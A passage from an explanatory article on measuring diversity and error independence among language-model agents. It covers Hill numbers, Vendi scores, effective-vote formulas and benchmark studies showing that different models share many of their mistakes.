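| 2 | Inverse Simpson index, 1/Σ pᵢ² | 2.38 |
| Infinity | 1/(largest share) | 1.67 |

The inverse Simpson index is the easiest to interpret. The sum of the squared shares is 0.42, which is the probability that two answers drawn at random with replacement contain the same idea. With n equally common ideas, that probability would be 1/n, so 0.42 corresponds to 1/0.42 = 2.38 equally common ideas.

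The index therefore carries the same information as a disagreement rate, but on a more useful scale. Suppose another ten copies join, with four completely different ideas in the same proportions. Every Hill number doubles, while the disagreement rate rises only from 0.58 to 0.79. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) cites a proof that when all types are completely dissimilar, Hill numbers are the only measures that satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements, including that N equally common types should score N.

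### Adding similarity between types

Hill numbers depend on what someone decides to count as a type. Counting a bakery and a café as one idea instead of two lowers the order-1 number from 2.97 to 1.89. Biology has the same problem. In *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*, Nielsen, Pasarkar and colleagues (2025) calculated Hill numbers for UK coronavirus sequences under two standard variant classifications. The choice of classification changed both the overall level of diversity and its trend over time.

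In 2012, Leinster and Cobbold proposed a measure that accounts for partial similarity between types. It replaces each type's share with that type's average similarity to the whole population. If a bakery and a café have similarity 0.8 and all other pairs of different types have similarity 0, the bakery's share of 0.6 becomes 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.76. At order 2, the effective number is the reciprocal of the average similarity between two answers drawn at random, or 1/0.612 = 1.63 here.

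Kish's formula for effective votes divides k² by the sum of all entries in the correlation table, which gives the reciprocal of the average entry. This is Leinster and Cobbold's order-2 measure, with the correlation between errors in place of the similarity between species.

An average, however, doesn't show the pattern of similarities. For example, one set of four cards might have two identical red circles and two identical blue squares, while another has a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. Two cards have similarity 1 if they match in both shape and colour, 0.5 if they match in one, and 0 if they match in neither. The average similarity is 0.5 in both sets, and Leinster and Cobbold's measure gives 2 for both at every order. But the second set has four different cards rather than two, and a card's colour doesn't determine its shape as it does in the first set.

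### Building the Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, designed a measure that distinguishes the two sets. It works on outputs directly and needs no types:

1. Choose a similarity function and fill in a table with one row and one column per output. Every output has similarity 1 to itself, so the diagonal holds 1s.
2. Divide every entry by n, the number of outputs, so that the diagonal adds up to 1.
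3. Compute the eigenvalues of the table. They also add up to 1, and for a suitable similarity function none is negative.
4. Treat the eigenvalues as if they were shares of types, and take the exponential of their entropy.

If λᵢ are the eigenvalues, the score is

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the texts have nothing in common (s = 0), both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the score is 2. If they are identical (s = 1), the eigenvalues are 1 and 0 and the score is 1. At s = 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the score is 1.38.

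Pasarkar and Dieng proved the result that justifies treating eigenvalues as shares. If outputs of the same type are identical and outputs of different types have similarity 0, the non-zero eigenvalues equal the types' shares. The Vendi score of the ten business proposals is then 2.97, the same as the Hill number. If bakery and café instead have a similarity of 0.8, the score falls to 2.33, which is between the scores for counting them as two ideas and as one.

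The two sets of cards now get different scores. The set with duplicates has eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5 and scores 2, while the set of four different cards has eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0 and scores 2.83.

For texts, the similarity score usually comes from embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, which define a direction in space. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such directions, so it is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

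### Orders and properties

As with Hill numbers, there is a Vendi score for each order q:

VS = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The original score has order 1. At order 2 it is 1/Σ λᵢ², which physicists call the participation ratio. This equals the reciprocal of the average squared similarity, so it can be computed without eigenvalues. At infinite order the score is 1/λmax, which on a table of error correlations equals k/λmax, the eigenvalue version of effective votes. For any given table, the score never increases as the order rises.

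Low-order scores are more sensitive to rare outputs. In an example by Pasarkar and Dieng with four classes, one of them rare, the order-1 score was about 3, while lower-order scores were closer to 4. For image generators, they recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 to measure variety and infinite order to detect duplicates.

The order can determine whether the score rises or falls over time. Nielsen and colleagues found that when a new coronavirus variant took over, the score of order 0.1 dropped because the new variant's genomes were nearly identical. During the same transitions, the score rose sharply at high orders because two distinct variants were circulating side by side.

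Friedman and Dieng proved several properties of the order-1 score:

- It equals n when all n outputs are completely dissimilar and 1 when all are identical.
- Merging identical outputs into one, with their combined weight, doesn't change it.
- The order in which the outputs are listed doesn't matter.
- If groups have nothing in common, the score of the whole depends only on the groups' scores and relative sizes. Two equally large groups that each score 3 score 6 together.

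Pasarkar and Dieng write that the Vendi scores satisfy the same requirements as Hill numbers, including the rule that diversity should fall when similarities rise. The order-1 score can break this rule. Suppose text B has similarity 0.7 to both A and C, while A and C have similarity 0 to each other. The score is 1.93. If the similarity between A and C rises to 0.3, the score rises to 2.07. This happens because B is at first almost entirely a blend of A and C, so it adds little of its own, but A and C blend less well into B once they move closer together. This behaviour may be reasonable for some purposes, but it means that a higher score doesn't guarantee that the texts are further apart. The participation ratio can't rise in this way when no similarity is negative, because it depends only on the average of their squares.

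### Different formulas on the same table

Yang and colleagues compared teams of identical agents with teams of differently configured ones, using a measure called K*, or the effective channel count. They divide a table of cosine similarities by the sum of its diagonal, compute the entropy of the eigenvalues with base-2 logarithms, and raise 2 to the power of that entropy. Changing the base in both steps doesn't change the result, so K* is the same as the order-1 Vendi score.

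Effective rank is a related measure that can be confusing because its value depends on which matrix is used. Roy and Vetterli introduced it in 2007 for signal processing, as the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's singular values after rescaling them to add up to 1. Friedman and Dieng point out that the Vendi score is the effective rank of the similarity table. But Patel (2026), in *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, computes the effective rank of the matrix whose rows are the embeddings. If the embeddings have length 1, the singular values of that matrix are the square roots of the similarity table's eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes large and small values less unequal, so the count goes up.

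The following table applies all these formulas to the error correlations of the three agents in the running example and to three imaginary texts in which every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.888. That was the average similarity Patel measured among three copies with different role prompts.

| Formula | Three agents' error correlations | Three texts, all cosines 0.888 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank from singular values | 2.82 | 2.22 |
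| Vendi score of order 1, or K* | 2.46 | 1.37 |
| Participation ratio (order 2) | 2.19 | 1.16 |
| Reciprocal of the average entry (Kish) | 1.73 | 1.08 |
| Reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue (infinite order) | 1.70 | 1.08 |

The three texts that count as 2.2 effective agents have a Vendi score of about 1.4, but a reader who sees only the 2.2 will probably imagine a moderately varied team. Patel reports an effective rank of 2.17 and concludes that the committee is about as diverse as two independent lines of reasoning. That conclusion depends as much on the square roots used to compute effective rank as on the texts.

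The gap between formulas grows with the size of the population. Here every pair of outputs has similarity 0.4:

| Formula | 3 outputs | 10 outputs | 30 outputs | 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score of order 1 | 2.59 | 6.53 | 13.9 | 123 |
| Participation ratio | 2.27 | 4.10 | 5.32 | 6.22 |
| Kish's formula | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.38 | 2.50 |

As the number of agents grows, Kish's formula levels off at 2.5, as before, and the participation ratio at 1/0.4² = 6.25, while the order-1 Vendi score in this example has no upper limit. Averaging votes cancels whatever is individual to each output, but the Vendi score includes all the individual parts, however small. Someone collecting slogans may want those parts, but a thousand agents with a Vendi score of 123 could still supply only 2.5 independent votes.

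### Simpler measures

Many researchers report the mean pairwise distance, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity, instead of an effective number. One version averages over pairs of different outputs. The other, which Friedman and Dieng call IntDiv, also compares each output with itself, which multiplies the result by (n − 1)/n for n outputs. For the three texts above, the two versions give 0.112 and 0.075.

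Mean distance, like any average of similarities, can miss clusters of duplicates. Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules, using 2,500 molecules from each. One program ranked among the most diverse by mean distance but last by the Vendi score. Its molecules were very different on average, but they included clusters of exact or near duplicates.

Another approach is to group similar outputs and count the groups. This gives whole numbers that are easy to explain, but someone has to choose how similar two outputs must be to share a group. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026), a study of the opinions that language models express, uses a cosine threshold of 0.65 and reports how the counts change at other thresholds. Without personas, outputs from copies of the DeepSeek model formed an average of 61 groups per question at a threshold of 0.55, 114 at 0.65 and 183 at 0.75. With a one-sentence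 occupation as the persona, the averages were 72, 107 and 134, so the persona increased the number of groups at the lowest threshold and reduced it at the other two.

### The embedding model

All scores based on embeddings depend on the embedding model. When Patel switched embedding models, the average cosine among the three role-prompted copies rose from 0.888 to 0.908, and the effective rank fell from 2.17 to 2.09. Part of the change may be due to the questions, because Patel ran the second model on only 50 of the original 100.

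Rankings tend to be more stable than scores. Yao re-embedded the opinions of two language models with two other embedding models and ranked the experimental conditions by mean distance each time. These rankings correlated with the original ranking at 0.88 to 0.96, where 1 means the same order. When Yao repeated the comparison question by question, the correlations were lower, at 0.67 to 0.78. An embedding model may therefore be good enough to show that one type of prompt produces more variety over a hundred questions, but it may be less reliable for a single question.

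The count also depends on what kind of similarity the model captures. Two solutions to the same arithmetic problem will mention the same numbers and objects even if their methods are completely different. Patel acknowledges that similarity between embeddings of such texts partly reflects a shared topic rather than shared reasoning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation of K*, which measures variety in meaning and not necessarily in information useful for the task. For example, two explanations that differ only by a decisive minus sign can look identical.

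Preparing the texts can remove some of the irrelevant similarity. Yao first has a language model split each response into single opinions and discard facts, self-descriptions and polite remarks. Otherwise, phrases such as "I agree with your point" would make group discussions look different from separate answers even if they contained the same opinions. But the score is then an effective number of opinions, not of agents. Twenty DeepSeek copies without personas had a Vendi score of 26 on the average question, more than the number of copies, because each copy expressed many opinions.

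### Sample size and rarefaction

A larger sample usually contains more distinct outputs, so a population can look more varied because someone collected more outputs from it. Ecologists correct for this with rarefaction, which cuts every sample down to the size of the smallest one before comparing them. Yao draws 30 random subsamples of that size from each condition and averages the scores. Nielsen and colleagues score subsets of 100 viral sequences because the number collected per week varied from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

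Rarefaction can reverse a comparison. In the DeepSeek example with a threshold of 0.65, copies without personas produced 114 groups of opinions and copies with occupations produced 107. After rarefaction, the counts were 60 and 80, because the copies with occupations had expressed fewer opinions but those opinions were more spread out. The average distance between different outputs needs no correction, because its expected value doesn't depend on the sample size.

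Rarefied scores depend on the size of the smallest sample, so researchers can't compare them between studies whose smallest samples differ in size. Small subsamples also miss rare outputs, which may be the reason for running many agents.

Whether the Vendi score converges as the sample grows can depend on the similarity function. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) reports that fewer than 10,000 samples are enough for convergence when the function has a bounded number of dimensions, as cosine similarity between embeddings does. If each embedding has 384 numbers, at most 384 eigenvalues can be nonzero, so the score can't exceed 384. With a Gaussian similarity function, which has infinitely many dimensions, the scores failed to converge in numerical tests. The paper proposes a truncated score as a more realistic target in such cases. These results help little with a team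 of five agents, whose order-1 score can't exceed five and may be far from the score for a larger population of the same kind.

### Calibration against known populations

In theory the Vendi score runs from 1 to n, but real teams' scores fall in only part of this range. Repeated samples from one model are rarely identical, so their score is above 1. Unrelated texts rarely have a cosine of 0, so even a very varied team scores below n. This is partly because answers to the same question share a topic, and partly because embedding models tend to crowd texts into a limited range of directions.

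Suppose even unrelated answers to a question have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6. Three answers with exactly that pairwise similarity have a Vendi score of 2.15, so a team of three agents that scores 2.15 is as varied as three unrelated writers. Without this reference point, a reader would take the score to mean that about one of the three agents is redundant.

The most useful lower reference point is a set of repeated samples from a single agent, with the same questions, embedding model and number of outputs. Yang and colleagues found that teams of identically configured agents had an average K* of about 1.20 on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. If a team with different personas scored 1.3 on the same questions, its gain over ordinary random variation would be about 0.1, rather than the 0.3 suggested by comparing its score with 1.

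Texts by different people can provide an upper reference point. Friedman and Dieng used a collection of photographs, each captioned by five people. Each set of five human captions had a Vendi score of 4.88 on average. Five captions from a language model scored about 3 when the model used beam search, a method that looks for the most probable sentences.

The human score is close to the maximum because the similarity function compared short sequences of words. All five people described the same photograph, so a measure of meaning would have found much more overlap. The result shows that people word captions differently, but it is weak evidence of how differently they think.

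Low-quality outputs can also raise a score. When Friedman and Dieng generated captions using beam search with a penalty for similarity, a stronger penalty increased the Vendi score but made the captions less like those written by people. They warn that random noise can score very high and recommend reporting a measure of quality alongside the score. Random guessers likewise increase a team's effective votes without improving its decisions. Yang and colleagues therefore also calculate K* separately for the agents that answered correctly and for those that didn't, but this requires the answer key that K* was meant to make unnecessary.

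### Comparing two groups with β-Vendi

The scores so far describe variety within one population. Two groups can each be varied and still produce the same ideas, in which case there is little point in running both. Ecologists distinguish the diversity within a site, which they call alpha diversity, from the difference between sites, or beta diversity. Yao applies this distinction to the Vendi score:

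β-Vendi = VS(A and B together) − w_A × VS(A) − w_B × VS(B)

The weights w_A and w_B are the two groups' shares of all the outputs. If two equally large groups each have a score of 3 and their outputs have nothing in common, the combined score is 6 and β-Vendi is 3. If the groups instead contain the same outputs in the same proportions, the combined score is 3 and β-Vendi is 0.

Two random samples from the same source won't contain exactly the same outputs, so the practical minimum for β-Vendi is above 0. To estimate it, Yao repeatedly split the opinions of DeepSeek copies without personas into random halves. The halves differed only by chance, and the average β-Vendi between them was 4.0. The β-Vendi between these copies and copies run at a higher temperature was 3.3, which is below that minimum, so the higher temperature had no detectable effect on which opinions came up.

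Yao also calculates the share of one group's opinion clusters that have no close match in the other. This share was 29% for the random halves, so 29% of opinions being unmatched isn't good evidence that two groups think differently. Yao sensibly subtracts these minimum values before interpreting results, but they come from one condition of one model. Groups of a different size or spread would have different minimums, so a small excess isn't strong evidence that the groups differ.

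The same method could test for stable differences between agents by treating each agent's repeated answers to one question as a group. If β-Vendi between two agents is no higher than between random halves of one agent's answers, the score provides no evidence that the two are different agents.

### A benchmark of diversity measures

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (October 2026), Su, Wegmann and colleagues tested 21 measures on data whose diversity they could control. They varied three components separately: variety, balance and disparity. For the business proposals, variety is the number of different ideas, balance is how evenly the copies divide among them, and disparity is how much the ideas differ.

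For each component, Su and colleagues built series of five datasets in which only that component increased. Each dataset had 10,000 items, which were either artificial points in space or Wikipedia sentences on 10 to 50 topics. They scored each measure by the rank correlation between its ordering of the five datasets and the correct one.

On the artificial data, six measures achieved an average correlation of at least 0.9 on all three components, with little variation between repetitions, but none did so on real sentences. Mean pairwise distance, the most common measure in earlier research, had an average correlation about half as high on sentences as on artificial data. The order-1 Vendi score and a logarithmic version of the participation ratio both beat it on every component. On sentences, the Vendi score averaged 0.77, compared with 0.88 for the best measure, Graph Entropy. No measure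 responded to only one component, so a higher score could mean that a population has more ideas, a more even split or ideas that are further apart.

The results again depended on the embedding model. Mean distance correlated weakly with both variety and balance under one model, reasonably well with both under another, and strongly with balance but weakly with variety under a third. One of the researchers checked a sample of the sentences and found that about 18% had nothing to do with their assigned topic, which probably lowered the correlations somewhat.

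Su and colleagues recommend Graph Entropy first and the order-1 Vendi score second when no single component is of particular interest. However, Graph Entropy has a serious flaw for counting agents, because it ignores how large the distances between texts are. It takes the distances from one text to all the others, divides them by their sum, computes the entropy of the result, and adds up these entropies over all texts. Dividing by the sum leaves only the relative distances. Three texts with pairwise cosines of 0.888 therefore have the same Graph Entropy as three texts with pairwise cosines of 0, since in both cases each text is equally far from the other two. Graph Entropy would likewise stay the same if all the members of a team became more alike to the same degree.

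The benchmark also tests only whether a measure ranks datasets in the right order, so a measure could rank them all correctly and still give twice the true number of distinct outputs. The datasets contain thousands of sentences on dozens of topics, while a typical team might produce five or ten answers to one question. Su and colleagues' results are a good reason to prefer the Vendi score to mean distance when comparing large collections of text, but they don't show that a Vendi score of 1.4 means 1.4 agents.

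## Benchmark studies of errors shared by different models

Copies of one model share everything that models from different companies share, plus their weights. The number of mistakes that separately built models share therefore roughly indicates the most independence to expect from copies. This number is easy to measure because every model answers the same questions on a benchmark (a standard set of questions with known answers).

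### Hundreds of models on public leaderboards

Kim and colleagues collected 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options, from a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a company that hosts open models. They also collected 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks among the wrong options. On the HuggingFace questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Every HuggingFace pair and 97.5% of the Helm pairs agreed on wrong options more often than random picks would.

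A common origin explains some of this. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement on errors, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 14 points more often than two average models.

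Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A buyer who paid for both to check one against the other would have gotten little independent checking.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. They sorted 130 models from the HuggingFace leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores on both benchmarks, and the trend held in all 14 subjects of one benchmark. Kim and colleagues suggest that the trend has a partly harmless explanation, which is that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others and better models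 may be more likely to pick those.

### Models as judges and recruiters

Shared errors matter most when one model marks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. They measured similarity between models on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because models similar to an accurate judge tended to be accurate too. With accuracy held constant, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

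In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored only 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model scored 51%. Using a different model as the judge instead of a copy therefore reduces favouritism only to the extent that the new judge makes different mistakes from the model it judges.

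Kim and colleagues also studied hiring. They asked 20 models to rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and they rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves. They treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure is probably too high, because subtracting the same human rating from both models' ratings creates a correlation by itself. This correlation would be 0.5 if all three ratings were independent and equally noisy.

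They then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none, roughly the same share as if five or six firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and every firm should have rejected them, so the 20% isn't purely a measure of shared mistakes.

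In a simulated labour market, firms hired better applicants when each used one of the newest models than when each picked a model at random, even though the newest models' ratings were more alike. Hiring was worst when all firms used the same randomly chosen model.

### Nine judges from seven developers

Kohli's study of a nine-model panel gives the clearest count of effective votes. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, classified 1,000 pairs of sentences. Kohli drew equal numbers of pairs with low, moderate and high disagreement among human annotators. The models answered in one word at temperature 0, and their individual error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

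The correlation between two models' errors (phi) averaged 0.391 across the 36 pairs of models and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The nine votes were therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Votes from five of the models were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes on average, and votes from an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.56.

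To measure how much this reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel with the same individual weaknesses but independent votes. Kohli tabulated how often each model gave each answer when each label was correct, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. The simulation then drew nine votes independently from these tables, 10,000 times per item. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real one. Kohli repeated the comparison on a second collection of sentence pairs (SNLI) and on two tasks, choosing the likelier of two explanations (AlphaNLI) and choosing the better of two chatbot replies (RewardBench).

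| Task | Effective votes | Real majority | Best single model | Independent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Chatbot replies (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best single model is slightly unfair to the panel, because nobody can tell which model is best without an answer key. But the vote among nine models still loses to one of them on three tasks out of four, which is a poor return for paying to run all nine.

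New wording, a reversed order of labels and a temperature of 0.5 hardly affected the count, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, and the majority's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Because all nine models received the same altered prompt in each check, the results don't show what would happen if each model received a different one. Kohli acknowledges that persona prompts might change the pattern.

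Kohli also reports that pairs of models from the same developer were only slightly more alike than other pairs, but the panel contained just two same-developer pairs. Their phi values were 0.437 and 0.435, against an average of 0.389 for the rest. The three most similar pairs, including Claude and Gemini with the highest value of 0.60, all combined models from different developers.

More complex ways of counting the votes helped little. Dawid-Skene, a standard method that estimates each voter's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without an answer key, lowered accuracy on the main task from 72.0% to 70.7%, probably because it counts agreement between correlated models as evidence of reliability. Weighting models by their known accuracy raised accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. A third method, which gives less weight to models whose errors overlap, closed a fifth of the gap on the chatbot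 task but made the majority vote worse on the explanation task.

### Comparing the panel with human annotators

Kohli estimates that a panel of ten human annotators supplies 5.79 effective votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, about twice as many as a panel of nine models. Solving Kish's formula for the average correlation between the humans gives 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. With those correlations, a panel of nine humans, the same size as the model panel, would supply about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 effective votes.

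Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the 100 that annotators had given it, treating the annotators as interchangeable. If 70 of the 100 had answered "neutral", each simulated annotator answered "neutral" with probability 0.7. A simulated annotator's label could come from a careful reader on one item and a careless one on the next. Statistically, this is the same as sampling repeatedly from one model whose answer probabilities match the crowd's.

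This pooling probably barely distorts the average. If the same 100 people had labelled every item, the average covariance between two of them would depend almost entirely on the totals for each item, which the simulation preserves. But pooling hides how much human panels differ, and whether a group of annotators misreads sentences in the same way.

The answer key is a bigger problem, because it is the majority vote of the same 100 people. Their most popular answer counts as correct even if they misread the sentence, so only the models can be collectively wrong.

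An invented example illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose each item has two possible labels, and the majority's share of the crowd varies evenly between 50% and 100%. If annotators are scored against the crowd's majority label, the error correlation between two of them is 0.11, and nine of them supply 4.8 effective votes. Suppose an expert with better information then overturns the majority on one item in five, regardless of how large the majority was. With the annotators' answers unchanged, the correlation rises to 0.27 and the effective votes fall to 2.9.

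So the human figures are likely to be too high, perhaps by a lot. The comparison still shows that the models depart together from the crowd's reading more often than individual members of the crowd do. To show that people's mistakes are more independent than the models', a study would need an answer key that didn't come from the crowd.

### Other panels and newer models

Separate evidence from other tasks points to similarly small numbers of independent agents. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026) asked five small models which packages in Fedora Linux were relevant to cryptography. All five gave usable answers for 63,529 packages. The number of "yes" votes per package had a variance of 1.17, compared with 0.38 for independent votes with the same overall share of "yes". The ratio of these variances, called the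 design effect, is 3.1, so the five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations.

This calculation uses votes instead of errors, so it also counts correct agreement as dependence and is a poor guide to how many mistakes the models shared. Five flawless models, for example, would always vote alike and score 1. On 390 packages that Hirsch and colleagues checked by hand, the majority was right 73% of the time and the best single model 76%. Both figures rose to 85% after the researchers rewrote the prompts for individual models, although they tuned the prompts on the same 390 packages.

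Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested a panel of 15 newer models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a mixture of fairly easy benchmarks and on the harder MMLU-Pro. The average correlations correspond to 2.0 effective votes on the mixture and 2.4 on MMLU-Pro under Kish's formula.

| Panel | Release years of models | Average correlation | Effective votes | Ceiling |
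|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirsch and colleagues, 5 models (votes, not errors) | 2023–2025 | 0.52 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Kohli, 9 models, MNLI | 2024–2025 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Chen, 15 models, easier mixture | 2025–2026 | 0.46 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Chen, 15 models, MMLU-Pro | 2025–2026 | 0.38 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues tested older models, from 2025 or earlier. The number of effective votes has stayed near two across these generations of models. Chen's data date from June 2026, so they don't cover models released later that year.

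Turkmen and colleagues measured the hidden correlations between models that determine their error floor, the lowest error rate a team could reach however many models it included. The average was 0.55 for 12 models on medical questions and 0.90 on judging whether film reviews were positive. These are not phi values, which would be lower. If each model were wrong on 6% of the film reviews, the floor would be 5.1%. At the same accuracy, a hidden correlation of 0.55 would lower the floor to 1.8%.

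Even this floor may be too low. Turkmen and colleagues found that their model of shared error closely reproduced how often many of the 12 models failed together. But Chen tested the same kind of error model on 67 language models and 330 mathematics problems, and it predicted that all 67 would fail on about 2% of the problems, when all 67 actually failed on 5%. That 5% is only 17 problems, so the estimate is rough. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, since they would cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

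Voting cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong, but this is rare, and most voting errors occur on questions that some models answer correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the collective "knows" the answer, because at least one of 15 agents guessing at random on four-option questions would be right 98.7% of the time. A more informative result is that models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

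### Choosing models that make different mistakes

Choosing models whose errors overlap less may improve a team's accuracy. Turkmen and colleagues built teams one model at a time, each time adding the one that supplied the most new information about the correct answer. On the medical questions, their five-model teams were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for teams of the five most accurate models and about 17% for the best single model. Selecting teams this way therefore reduced the error rate by less than one percentage point.

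Much of that gain came from mixing developers. In this study, models from the same family had hidden correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the medical questions, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different families. Chen found a much smaller difference on both sets of benchmarks, and so did Kohli. Family seems to matter, but how much depends heavily on the models and the task.

A lower error correlation doesn't guarantee fewer shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how often two models accept the same false claim in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers called probes to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted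 fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Replacing a copy with a weaker but less similar model may not reduce shared mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each accept 20% of false claims. Both accept the same 9.8% of false claims if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 8.2% if the correlation is 0.26, and 4% if their errors are independent. But if a replacement lowers the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and accepts 26% of false claims, the shared mistakes return to 9.8%.

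In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose models without an answer key. They took 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs, as a zip program does. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. To remove the effects of text length and of which characters the texts used, they repeated the compression with each text's bytes shuffled and compared the results.

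Pairs whose writing differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, which used entirely different questions. The relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity in meaning. Differences in meaning, measured with embeddings, did not predict fewer shared errors once the compression measure was held constant. This is a reason not to pick a team of voters by embedding-based diversity scores.

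Five-model teams chosen for a high Vendi score on the compression measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other teams of similar accuracy, but only slightly more correct ones. A team gave no answer unless three members agreed, which is why many of the avoided mistakes became abstentions.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

The obvious explanation for these shared errors is that developers train on much of the same public text, so a misconception that is widespread on the internet can end up in every model. The benchmark studies support this only indirectly, because none of them trained models on separate bodies of text and compared the errors.

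Goel and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. A Falcon model had CAPA scores of 0.02 to 0.04 with similar models from Mistral and Meta before this training, and 0.16 to 0.17 afterwards. They suggest that developers may use similar instruction data. But CAPA also rises when models become more confident in the answers they share, so new shared mistakes may not account for the whole increase.

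In the same comparison, a Falcon model with a different architecture, Mamba, scored only 0.06 to 0.07 with the tuned Mistral and Meta models. Goel and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models diverse. Their figures suggest it can help, although one model is too little evidence to settle the question.

Item difficulty for humans explains only a small part of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled errors among items of similar difficulty, the average phi fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Ambiguity may explain more of the unanimous failures. Of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, 36 were in the third of items with the most human disagreement, and on average 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models provided only 2.67 effective votes.

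Difficulty also can't explain why two models that both fail a question choose the same wrong option. They may both choose it because it is tempting, or because the answer key is mistaken, in which case every model that knows the right answer is marked wrong for the same choice.

A few errors in a benchmark's answer key can make accurate models look highly dependent. Suppose nine models answer yes-or-no questions, each is actually right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the key is wrong on 3% of the items, the models' measured errors have a correlation of 0.33, and the nine appear to supply 2.5 effective votes. For models that are right only 70% of the time, the same faulty key produces a correlation of 0.02. A low effective vote count is therefore weaker evidence of shared mistakes on an easy benchmark than on a hard one. Faulty keys could also account for some of the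 apparent convergence of better models.

Wrong answer keys are unlikely to account for all of the errors that models share. Items with a wrong key should be concentrated among those that the fewest models answer "correctly", but Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models was only slightly higher on those items than on others. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the answer key for their numerical estimation questions and flagged 5.5% of the items as possible mistakes. Removing these items changed the average error that the models shared on each item by only 5.3%.

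## Experiments that vary personas and models separately

The benchmark studies compared models that differ in weights, training data and developer. They don't show what happens when copies of one model receive different persona prompts, or whether mixing prompts works as well as mixing models. To answer those questions, researchers have to vary prompts and models separately.

### Four kinds of team

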